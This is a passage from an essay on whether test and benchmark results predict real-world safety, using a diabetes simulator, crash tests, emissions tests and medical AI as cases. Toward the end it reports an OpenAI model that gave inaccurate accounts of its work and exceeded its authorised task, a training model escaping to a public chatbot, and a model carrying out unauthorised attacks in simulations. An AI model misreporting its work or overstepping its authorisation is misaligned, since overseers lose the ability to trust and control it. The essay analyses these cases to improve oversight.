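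The simulator therefore relied on the assumption that people with diabetes differ from one another in the same way as people without it. This was a reasonable stopgap, but diabetes adds other differences. When glucose runs low, a healthy body releases the hormone glucagon, which makes the liver release more glucose. In people with type 1 diabetes, this response tends to fade over the years (though not every study finds this), so someone who has had the disease for twenty years may have less protection against low glucose than someone recently diagnosed. A sample of healthy people can't show that variation, and the 2008 simulator didn't include glucagon anyway.

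### What the FDA accepted

Cobelli (2022) reports in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008 and, on 17 April, allowed a trial in people based on simulated tests alone. Approval for the Italian part of the trial followed on 20 May.

The FDA's acceptance covered the animal stage of testing for insulin controllers, and trials in people still had to follow. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that simulation was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials" and that it would be premature to speak of FDA approval. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA had accepted both the original simulator and the 2013 version for a single meal only. A developer could simulate a whole day, but the result would not be realistic because the virtual patient's response to insulin never changed between breakfast and dinner.

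Before the acceptance, the developers had made three comparisons with data from people with diabetes. They checked that a unit of insulin lowered glucose by a realistic range of amounts across the virtual population. They also reproduced glucose records of children from a clinical study and of adults in whom doctors had deliberately brought on moderately low glucose. The last comparison tested how glucose changes once a low has started, but it doesn't show how often lows will occur when an algorithm controls the insulin dose.

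Cobelli, Maran and colleagues (2010) report in *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* that designing the controller, testing it and getting permission in three countries took less than six months, where animal trials would have taken years. In the first trial, twenty adults each spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. The controller set their insulin doses in one session, and they set their own under a doctor's supervision in the other. With the controller, episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night spent in a narrow target range rose from 64% to 78%.

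Other groups followed. Between March 2008 and August 2014, developers in about 16 projects submitted 140 versions of their algorithms for formal testing. The Jaeb Center, a research organisation with its own full copy of the simulator, ran the tests, so developers did not assess their own work. But each project submitted nearly nine versions on average, all tested on the same 300 virtual patients. Some resubmissions presumably corrected ordinary mistakes. Others may have tuned the algorithm to those particular patients, which is the problem of choosing the best of many policies on one test.

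### The missing lows

As more trials reported results, it became clear that the simulator's main fault was producing too little low glucose. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) write in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that low glucose was much more frequent in patients than in the virtual ones. This fault is especially serious because an insulin controller that gives too much insulin can kill somebody overnight, while leaving glucose too high does harm over years.

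Part of the fault lay in how the model treated falling glucose. In the 2008 version, muscle and fat took up glucose at the rate

$$U=\frac{\left[V_{m0}+V_{mx}X\right]G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}$$

where $X$ is the effect of insulin, $G_t$ is the amount of glucose in the tissues, and the other symbols are constants for each patient. As $G_t$ falls, so does $U$, and the fall slows itself down. Experiments on patients had shown that insulin's effect actually gets stronger as glucose drops into the low range. The 2013 version therefore has

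$$U=\frac{\left[V_{m0}+V_{mx}X\,(1+r_1\cdot\text{risk})\right]G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}$$

The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's normal level, grows as glucose falls below that level, and stays constant below 60 mg/dL. If $r_1\cdot\text{risk}$ reaches 1, for example, the same insulin has twice the effect.

The developers also added glucagon, with a weaker response in virtual patients who had had diabetes longer. They lowered the average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL because patients in recent trials had aimed for about 120, and they removed virtual patients with implausible combinations of parameters.

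### Checking the revision

Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the details of the check against trial data. It used 24 patients who had eaten dinner and breakfast in a clinic on two occasions, which gave 96 records of glucose after a meal. For each record, the researchers gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and the same insulin. They then picked the virtual adult with the closest curve, using

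$$\text{FIT}=1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k\left(G_{\text{meas}}(t_k)-G_{\text{sim}}(t_k)\right)^2}{\sum_k\left(G_{\text{meas}}(t_k)-G_{\text{mean}}\right)^2}}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a flat line at the patient's own average scores 0.

| | Patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
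| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |

The 2008 version matched average glucose to within 1 mg/dL but missed about half the lows. Anyone who had checked it only against average glucose or time spent too high would have called it excellent.

The figures for the old version also make it look better than it was. For every record, the researchers had chosen the best match from 100 virtual adults after seeing the patient's actual results, and the lows were still missing. Because the new version's matches were chosen the same way, the 32 episodes in the last column show that the new virtual population usually includes someone whose glucose behaves like the patient's, not that the simulator can forecast a patient's glucose. The matched virtual adult could otherwise be quite different from the patient. Body weight differed by 18% on average, and the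 amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers differed by 67%. No single virtual adult could match the same patient at both dinner and breakfast.

The revised version instead overestimates the time patients spent below 70 mg/dL by 50%. In a safety test, overestimating this time is better than underestimating it, but a controller tuned to the revised version might give too little insulin.

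The developers of the UVA/Padova simulator have since addressed its single-meal limit. In the first two versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at any time of day, according to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, based on data from patients with type 1 diabetes.

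### Two lessons from the simulator

The FDA's decision looks right in hindsight, largely because it was so narrow. The FDA was deciding only whether a small, closely supervised trial could start. Patients would be in hospital, where doctors taking frequent blood samples could catch problems that the simulation had missed. Data from the trials then exposed the simulation's fault. If the FDA had accepted the same simulated results as grounds for selling a controller, patients at home, many of them asleep, would have been the first to experience the low blood sugar missing from the simulation.

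A simulator can be accurate about nearly everything but wrong about the event that matters most for safety, because that event is rare and the data used to build the simulator contain few examples of it. A regulator should ask for a separate comparison of how often that event occurs in the simulator and in real use.

People tend to overstate a narrow acceptance when they repeat it. The 2026 paper *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* calls the simulator "approved" by the FDA and credits it with extremely high clinical reliability. The paper's tests used Simglucose, a free reimplementation with 30 virtual patients instead of 300. Simglucose reproduces the simulator's 2008 version, which missed half the glucose lows.

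The simulator's official uses have also grown. In 2016 the FDA let patients dose insulin from the readings of one glucose sensor, the Dexcom G5, without a finger-prick test to confirm them. Viceconti and colleagues argue that a clinical trial could hardly have shown whether this was safe, because it would have needed a huge number of patients to catch the rare large sensor errors. Part of the evidence was a simulation of 40,000 virtual people. According to Cobelli's slides, it combined each of 200 bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, then repeated every combination with a reduced ability to notice low blood sugar. For a danger that depends on an unusual body, the sample is therefore closer to 200 than to 40,000.

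### Crash tests and the other side of the car

Car makers have had far longer than AI companies to learn how to pass a standard test. In 2012 IIHS, the institute that checked Waymo's crash record, introduced the small overlap test. To imitate a crash into a tree or pole, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front end, on the driver's side. The newspaper item *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (The Day, 2016) reports that thirteen makers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, almost three-quarters of which earned the top rating, "good".

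IIHS wanted to know whether carmakers had strengthened the whole car or only the side it tested. *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes how it took seven small SUVs with a good rating on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating, and the others ranged from acceptable to poor. Leaving out the passenger's side mattered, since IIHS counted more than 1,600 front-seat passengers who died in frontal crashes in 2014.

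Few tests are as similar as those of the left and right sides of one car, yet these SUVs failed step 2 (whether a result holds on similar tests) by a wide margin. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because cars are not quite symmetrical and a fix for one side may not suit the other. But in at least one car that the institute examined, engineers could see reinforcement on the driver's side that was missing on the passenger's.

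The institute responded by adding the missing passenger-side test, which is virtually identical to the original except that the impact is on the other side and a second dummy sits in the passenger seat (IIHS, 2017). *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* explains that makers now had to do acceptably well on both sides to earn the institute's highest award.

Crash ratings have still predicted deaths on the road. The institute's researchers have compared its ratings with national records of fatal crashes. They found that drivers of cars rated good in the older frontal test, which has a wider overlap, were about 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the side-impact test, a 2011 study found a reduction of about 70% for crashes on the driver's side, with smaller reductions for the grades in between. Both studies come from the institute that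 runs the tests. The side-impact study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight, but cautious people may also choose highly rated cars, and those cars may have other safety features. Still, careful drivers alone are unlikely to explain an effect that is this large and shrinks step by step with the rating.

Building cars to pass a test can also make them safer, as it did on the driver's side. But it would have been a mistake to treat the driver's rating as evidence of the passenger's safety.

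### Exhaust fumes in the laboratory and on the road

Emissions tests were much worse at predicting results in use. For decades, EU authorities approved cars on a laboratory roller, where every car followed the same published sequence of speeds. Makers could legally prepare for the test, for instance with special tyres and favourable temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records and found that real emissions were about 9% higher than the official ones for cars sold in 2001, and about 42% higher for those sold in 2015. Driving conditions alone can't explain why the gap grew so much. Makers were improving their test results faster than their cars' fuel economy on the road.

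The gap was even larger for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EU limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre. In 2014 the ICCT published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, whose emissions averaged about seven times the limit. A year later, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test.

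From September 2017, new models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads with measuring equipment attached to the car. The road test has a tolerance, called the conformity factor, which multiplies the laboratory limit:

$$\text{road limit}=\text{conformity factor}\times 80\text{ mg/km}$$

| Applies to new models from | Conformity factor | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
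| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The early factor gave makers time to redesign their engines, and the later ones are meant to cover only the measurement error of portable equipment. Critics, including the cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid, fairly objected that a factor of 2.1 allowed cars to emit twice the legal limit. But even with this generous tolerance, the road test ruled out cars emitting seven times the limit, which the strict laboratory test had let through.

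### AI medical devices after authorisation

There is less evidence on AI products. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with its records of recalls. Of 950 devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 (about 6%) had been involved in 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls were concentrated among devices without clinical validation (tests with patients or their data).

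This comparison of records fits the idea that testing in realistic conditions finds faults earlier, but it was not an experiment, and other explanations are plausible. Companies listed on the stock exchange made a little over half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices are probably in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and they may have better systems for reporting one. A recall may also concern a cable or screen rather than the AI, and some recalls are only software updates. Conversely, a device that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled, because each doctor sees too few cases to notice.

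A study of a single model can answer the question more directly. The software company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was part of the hospitals' record-keeping software and had no FDA authorisation. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of its warnings across 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

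The researchers used the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the warning level they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

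Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it and that the researchers had not done so. The result also depends on how one defines sepsis and when it begins, and it comes from one hospital system. These are equally good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.63 or the company's own figures everywhere. A hospital that buys the model because of the company's figures assumes that they will hold there.

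### Reinforcement learning in patients

Doctors have tested at least one RL dosing system on patients. In 2023 a team in China published a trial in *Nature Medicine* with 16 hospital patients who had type 2 diabetes. The system had learned from hospital records and recommended insulin doses under doctors' supervision. Average daily glucose fell from about 200 to about 155 mg/dL, without any severe lows. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have happened in any hospital stay with regular meals and insulin. By the 3/n rule (slightly rough for so few people), seeing no severe lows in 16 patients is compatible with a risk as high as nearly one in five.

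It is harder to say whether any authority has approved a medical product with a policy trained by RL. The FDA's public list of AI devices gives the maker, the date and the medical field, but not the training method. Published RL controllers for type 1 diabetes have mostly been tested only in simulation. The 2026 controller mentioned above, which combines RL with a conventional method and a safety limiter, was tested on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. Therefore, no record comparable to the one for crash tests yet shows how well simulated RL results predict safety in use.

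### What made a test predictive

Crash tests predicted deaths best, and the most likely reason is that they subject the finished product to the harmful event itself, with a dummy's head hitting a real dashboard. The emissions test measured the right gas from a real car, but in conditions that customers rarely drove in. The sepsis model's published accuracy came from other hospitals' patients, and the variation among diabetic patients in the 2008 simulator had to be inferred from people without diabetes.

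The cheapest way to pass a test seems to matter just as much. Nobody has found a way to protect a dummy in a 40 mph crash without also protecting a driver, so a maker who cares only about the rating still has to build a stronger car. With emissions, passing the test with software was cheaper than cleaning the exhaust. Public AI benchmarks are more like the emissions test, because a model can gain points by memorising the answers. A regulator considering a benchmark could ask a few engineers how they would pass it at the lowest cost, and whether doing so would make customers any safer.

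Someone also kept comparing the crash tests and the simulator with real outcomes and changed them when they fell short. IIHS found the weak passenger side four years after it introduced the small overlap test, and the simulator's developers submitted their revision five years after the first acceptance. The laboratory emissions cycle stayed in use while the gap between its results and real-world emissions grew for well over a decade, even though independent researchers were publishing the figures.

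These few well-known cases differ in so many ways that nobody could prove which feature explains their results. In each case, somebody had also counted the deaths, the lows or the milligrams. Most AI benchmarks have no such count, so users can't tell whether a benchmark predicts safety very well or not at all.

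## Evidence that would link a benchmark result to a safe product

A regulator who receives an excellent benchmark score can ask the company for bridging evidence that connects the score to the product. Each of the four steps from a score to a claim of safety requires different evidence, as an invented example shows.

### An invented insulin adviser

A company has used reinforcement learning to train an insulin adviser for adults with type 1 diabetes. A sensor sends glucose readings to the patient's phone, the policy suggests a dose, and the patient accepts or ignores it. The company has tested the policy in a simulator on 300 virtual adults, each for one simulated year. Their glucose was in the target range 88% of the time, more than with any competing product, and none had a severe event, in which glucose falls so low that the patient needs someone else's help.

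The regulator will accept at most one severe event per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one person using the adviser for a year. If nobody has a severe event in $T$ patient-years, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate at about $3/T$. The regulator therefore needs

$$T=\frac{3}{0.01}=300$$

event-free patient-years. The company has simulated exactly that many, but they show only how often severe events happen to virtual adults in this simulator, and the regulator's limit concerns people.

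| Claim | After the simulator score | Study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does well on these 300 virtual adults | Likely | A rerun by an outside laboratory |
| It does well on other virtual adults and in other simulators | Open | Hidden patients, planned variations and a second simulator |
| Lows are as common in the simulator as in real patients | Open | A comparison with recorded glucose data |
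| Patients use the advice as the simulator assumes | Open | Trials in a clinic, then at home |
| Severe events stay within the limit | Open | 300 event-free patient-years of real use |
| They stay within it after the adviser goes on sale | Open | Monitoring, with agreed triggers for withdrawal |

### Rerunning the test

To check step 1, whether the score is correct, an outside laboratory should rerun the test on the exact policy the company wants to sell. It should use several random seeds for the meals and sensor errors, because the company's simulated year may have been lucky. The company should also disclose how many policies it trained before picking this one. If it plans to retrain the policy after approval, the laboratory also needs to repeat the training to see how much the resulting policies differ.

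Paskov and colleagues suggest further practices, such as specifying sample sizes and statistical tests, disclosing the test settings, and showing that the test data wasn't used in development. They also want tests to be portable, so that another organisation can run them on its own computers with little extra engineering. Otherwise an authority may have to accept a company's figures because it can't get the test to work.

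The laboratory should then add virtual adults that the company has never seen, drawn in the same way as the original ones. Suppose the 300 familiar patients average 88% time in range and 100 hidden ones average 82%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between patients in both groups. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{300}+\frac{10^2}{100}}\approx1.2$$

A 6-point gap is about five times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The company has probably tuned the policy to the familiar patients, perhaps without meaning to.

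The laboratory should limit the number of attempts and replace the hidden patients from time to time, or the company may end up tuning the policy to them too.

### Variations that the company did not choose

Evidence for step 2, whether the result holds on similar tests, can come from a second simulator, which should be built by a different team and use different equations. A free copy of the first simulator would share its faults, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the result holds.

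Testing a planned set of variations gives more detail. Before any testing, the regulator lists how patients and their circumstances are likely to differ, with a range for each factor. For the insulin adviser, the list might include insulin sensitivity, sensor delay, exercise, the patient's errors in estimating meals, and forgotten doses. Three levels for each of these five factors make $3^5=243$ combinations.

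Someone other than the company should choose which combinations to test, since the company will think first of the conditions it has prepared for. The regulator can publish the ranges the product must handle but keep the chosen combinations secret. The report should give the worst results as well as the average. With 243 combinations, a few will look bad by chance, so the laboratory should retest the worst ones on new virtual patients before anyone draws conclusions from them.

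Even a large family covers only the differences that somebody thought of, but finding the cause of the failures can suggest others to test. Suppose the adviser does badly when the sensor runs 15 minutes late. Engineers find that the policy recommends a second dose too soon because the sensor readings don't yet show the effect of the first. If they are right, the adviser should also fail in patients who absorb insulin slowly, even with a perfect sensor, and it should do better if the policy receives data on how much insulin is still active. The laboratory can test both predictions. A similar diagnosis of MBPO's failures led researchers to the same flaw in two later algorithms, which a list of failed tasks could not have done.

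### Assessing the simulator itself

Step 3 is to check whether the result holds under the operating conditions. All the evidence so far comes from simulators, so the regulator needs to know how far to trust them. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), a guidance document that builds on the engineering standard ASME V&V 40, gives a detailed method. Credibility here means trust in a model's predictions, based on all available evidence. Over nine stages, the company defines what it will use the simulation for, plans how to show that the simulation is good enough, and then carries out the plan and reports on it.

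A credibility assessment begins with the question of interest, which is the real-world decision or concern that the simulation will help to settle. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) gives the narrower example of whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load that its maker expects. The next step is to define the context of use, which states what the simulation contributes to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

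The company then assesses model risk, the possibility that the simulation will lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the simulation (model influence) and how bad a wrong decision would be (decision consequence). The same simulator can therefore be good enough for one decision but not another.

| | Starting a small clinic trial | Selling the adviser on simulated results alone |
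|---|---|---|
| Question | Can 20 supervised adults use it for five days without a dangerous low? | Do adults at home have at most one severe event per 100 patient-years? |
| Other evidence | A software review and frequent blood tests during the trial | None |
| Model influence | Medium | As high as possible |
| If the decision is wrong | Staff can treat a low within minutes | A patient may die at night |

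In the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, someone asked whether a company could get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulation alone. An FDA reviewer replied that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". He thought a mixture of simulated and real trials would be easier.

The higher the model risk, the more rigorous the supporting evidence has to be. Under V&V 40, a company rates its evidence on a set of credibility factors, each with levels of rigour. One factor is the number of physical samples in a comparison, and its levels are one sample, several, and enough for a statistical conclusion. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists 13 factors, grouped under verification, validation and applicability.

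Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. Engineers run it on problems with known exact answers to find programming errors, then refine the calculation to see how much the result changes. If halving the simulator's time step moves a virtual patient's lowest glucose from 72 to 71 mg/dL, the error is small. A drop to 58 would mean the original calculation had missed an episode of low glucose. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) warns that a check on one typical virtual patient may miss large errors in others, and suggests concentrating on the expected worst cases if computing time is short.

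Validation tests whether the equations describe the real world, so it requires real data. The data must be independent of those used to build the model, since a model will usually fit the data its makers adjusted it to. Engineers can validate the pump model on a laboratory bench, one virtual patient against the person it represents, or the whole virtual population against a real one. For the insulin adviser, the population comparison is the most important, and it must include how often low blood sugar occurs.

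Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, say that a more complex model is not necessarily more credible. It usually needs more parameters, some of them very uncertain, and basic mistakes become harder to find. They also say that a model can match an experiment and still deserve little trust if its assumptions are very uncertain.

Applicability is how closely the validation matches the context of use. In an example from the same paper, engineers want to predict how bone will change around an artificial hip, but they measure the strain on a synthetic bone in a laboratory. Patients' bones vary in shape and quality, and people put different loads on them, so even perfect agreement in the laboratory would not fully validate the predictions for patients. Data from hospital meals would likewise not fully validate the insulin adviser for home use, because people at home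 drink wine and go running. The measured quantity matters too. A simulator validated on average glucose may be of little use for questions about severe lows, as was the case with the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator.

The FDA recommends that the company justify its plan and ask the agency for comments before gathering the evidence. Afterwards, the company has to argue that the results are adequate for the stated use. Neither the guidance nor V&V 40 has a formula for judging adequacy, so the company and the agency have to rely on judgement. A company that misses some of its own goals may still argue that the evidence is sufficient. This flexibility is sensible when the miss is trivial, but a regulator should compare the final argument with the original plan.

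The FDA's guidance is a nonbinding recommendation limited to models built on physical or biological principles. It therefore applies to the equations of the simulated body but not to the RL policy that sets the dose. For AI models in drug applications, the agency has proposed a separate seven-step method that also starts from a question of interest and a context of use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*. Most public AI benchmarks would be hard to take through even the start of either process, because nobody has stated which real-world decision the score should inform.

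### From the clinic to the home

Once the simulator passes this assessment, the company can start trials in stages, each under conditions closer to ordinary use. The bounds in the table apply only if no severe events occur.

| Stage | Patients and time | Patient-years | Upper bound per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, with doctors present | 20 adults, 5 days | 0.27 | About 1,100 |
| Home, with remote supervision | 100 adults, 3 months | 25 | 12 |
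| Home, ordinary use | 600 adults, 6 months | 300 | 1 |

The clinic trial provides almost no information about the rate of severe events. It is meant to catch gross errors while a doctor can correct them and to compare the simulator's predictions with real glucose curves. The second stage shows how often patients ignore the advice or forget to report a meal. Only the last stage is large enough to test the limit. It is unusually large, since a typical trial for the highest-risk devices has just over 100 patients, according to Viceconti and colleagues (2017).

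A good product can easily fail a trial that allows no events at all. Suppose the adviser's true rate is 0.2 per 100 patient-years, five times better than the limit. The chance of getting through 300 patient-years without an event is $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%. A longer trial can tolerate an event or two and still support the same conclusion:

| Severe events allowed | Patient-years needed | Chance that this good product passes |
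|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 1 | 474 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before the trial begins. If it starts with the first row and moves to the next whenever an event occurs, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Simulated patients may be able to replace some real ones in a trial. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method that combines a real trial with a simulated one. The more closely the two agree, the more virtual patients count towards the result, up to a limit set in advance. The method treats a simulation that predicts too many failures differently from one that predicts too few, because predicting too few is more dangerous.

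For very rare harms, however, it can be misleading if the simulation and the second-stage trial agree that there are no severe events. Even if the adviser's true rate were 5 per 100 patient-years, five times the limit, a trial of 25 patient-years would have a 29% chance of finding none. Mild lows are a better test of the simulator because they are much more common. The company would then need separate evidence of how often a mild low becomes severe.

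A good simulation can sometimes reproduce even a surprising trial result. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a study that compared two heart defibrillators on more than 11,000 virtual hearts and got the same result as a real trial, which had contradicted its investigators' hypothesis. The real trial came first, though, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

### Counting harm after the sale

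To determine whether good performance means an acceptable rate of harm (step 4), researchers have to count the harm. In the trial's plan, they should define a severe event in advance and describe how they will detect one, because a patient who recovers at home with a partner's help may never mention it. Asking every patient each week will reveal more events than waiting for complaints.

The trial should include any safeguards, such as a shield, that will be part of the product, and the company should report how often they intervene. If a shield blocked 1 dose in 1,000 during the trial and blocks 1 in 100 a year later, something has changed, perhaps the sensor patients use, even if nobody has been harmed.

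Monitoring after the sale works best if the company and the regulator agree in advance what will trigger a withdrawal. Suppose 10,000 people use the adviser and the highest acceptable rate is about 8 severe events a month. They could agree to suspend sales, and return existing users to their previous treatment, if there are 17 or more events in a month. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, chance alone would cause a suspension in about 1 month in 180. If the true rate were twice the limit, the chance of a suspension would be about 50% each month and 88% within three months. A lower threshold would lead to earlier suspensions but more false alarms.

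An alert has limited use until somebody acts on it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. A trigger agreed in advance can shorten such a delay because nobody has to decide during the incident whether it is serious enough to act on.

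### Safety cases

This evidence can fill thousands of pages, so gaps may be hard to spot. A safety case, which the draft UN rules for automated cars require, organizes it into a structured argument. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

The case for the insulin adviser would start with the main claim that adults with type 1 diabetes who use it as instructed will have at most one severe event per 100 patient-years. Supporting claims might include that the trial patients resemble future customers, that the researchers found every severe event, and that the policy on sale is the one tested in the trial. Each claim needs evidence or further claims to support it. If a reviewer noticed that nobody older than 70 took part in the trial, the company would have to study older patients or restrict the main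 claim, and the product's label, to people under 70.

OpenAI proposed safety cases in September 2026, so the method may come to matter for general-purpose models too. The safety case for an AI agent that works on a customer's computer might claim that the agent never acts beyond what the customer has authorised. A high score on a test of this behaviour would be one piece of evidence. The company would also have to argue that the test covers the tools customers connect to the agent, and that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

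Critics object that a company can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Once it has announced a launch date, its engineers will look for reasons why the product is safe, and they can nearly always find some. This has happened outside AI with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

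The objection is a good reason not to accept a safety case merely because it is long and well organised. The company can help by writing down, before the trials, which results would make it abandon its main claim. If it can't name any, its argument doesn't depend on the evidence. The regulator can also appoint a second team, with access to the same data, to write the strongest case against the product. Both measures make it harder to hide a weak argument, though neither removes the pressure of a launch date.

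### Why a failure can count for more than a pass

A regulator can refuse a product for one good reason, but she needs evidence about all the important conditions of use to approve it. If an insulin adviser repeatedly causes severe low blood sugar in virtual patients who exercise, and its customers will exercise, she can withhold approval until the company has explained or fixed the problem. If it does well in that test, she still doesn't know how it handles sensor faults.

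Suppose 70% of the products companies submit are safe. A sound test passes 95% of the safe products, but it also passes 60% of the unsafe ones because it covers only some of the dangers. A flawed test also passes 60% of the unsafe products, but it passes only 70% of the safe ones. The table shows how likely a product is to be safe after each result.

| | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
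| Sound test | 79% | 23% |
| Flawed test | 73% | 64% |

With the sound test, a pass raises the regulator's confidence by 9 points and a failure lowers it by 47. With the flawed test, neither result changes it much. False alarms can therefore remove most of the difference between how much a failure and a pass change the regulator's confidence. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct work. A regulator who had refused products for failing those tasks would have refused some unfairly.

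Failures are easier to check than passes. A failed run leaves a record, so an engineer can check the glucose readings and recommended doses to see whether the policy made a mistake or the simulator produced an impossible result. The regulator should let the company appeal, and a second attempt should use new hidden patients so that the company can't pass by fixing only the failures it has seen.

A failed test justifies refusing a product only if the test covers conditions within the intended use and examines the product as customers will receive it. If an adviser is meant for adults, its failure with children doesn't show that it is unsafe for adults. Likewise, a model may score low because the test harness discards its notes, even though no customer would use such a harness.

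The asymmetry also disappears if a test is so thorough that unsafe products rarely pass. If only 5% of unsafe products passed the sound test, a pass would raise the regulator's confidence from 70% to 98%. The trial with 600 adults comes much closer to this standard than any benchmark because it measures the harm directly in the people who will use the product.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

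Failed tests can stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

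GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI found it hard to balance persistence with respect for the user's limits, since an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push past those limits. The change could have looked like pure progress on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks. OpenAI stopped the launch because of the safety failure, despite the gain in capability and without waiting for customers to be harmed. It plans to look for the cause while it continues to refine the model.

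The case has large gaps as evidence about testing. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the difference was or whether the tests were sound, so the results could be a false alarm. OpenAI also made the decision itself, whereas a regulator refusing a product on such grounds would have to show the company the evidence and probably defend it in court.

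The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, met OpenAI's requirements and went on sale. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. According to TNW, the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the product on sale may not behave the same way. Still, the result shows that a model can pass its maker's tests while having a dangerous tendency that the safeguards have to contain.

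### Cost, delay and products that need less

If each patient-year of the trial cost €5,000, the last stage of the insulin adviser's programme alone would cost €1.5 million. It would take at least six months, plus the time to recruit 600 people.

Delay can also harm patients. Suppose that 50,000 people could use the adviser, and that it would reduce their rate of severe events from 10 per 100 patient-years to 1. Each year of delay would then mean 4,500 preventable severe events. If the adviser instead doubled the rate, selling it to all of them without a trial would cause 5,000 extra events in the first year. The regulator doesn't know in advance which case is true. A gradual release is often the best compromise, because it lets the first few thousand users benefit while the regulator uses their results to decide whether others should follow.

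Companies can share some of the cost. The FDA has a procedure for assessing development tools, including simulators, that many companies can use for different devices. If the agency assesses a diabetes simulator once for a stated use, each new company has to show only that its product falls within that use. Vanschoren also recommends shared infrastructure for benchmarks, but he thinks authorities should consider updating safety benchmarks every six months. These updates would cost money and make it harder to compare products over time.

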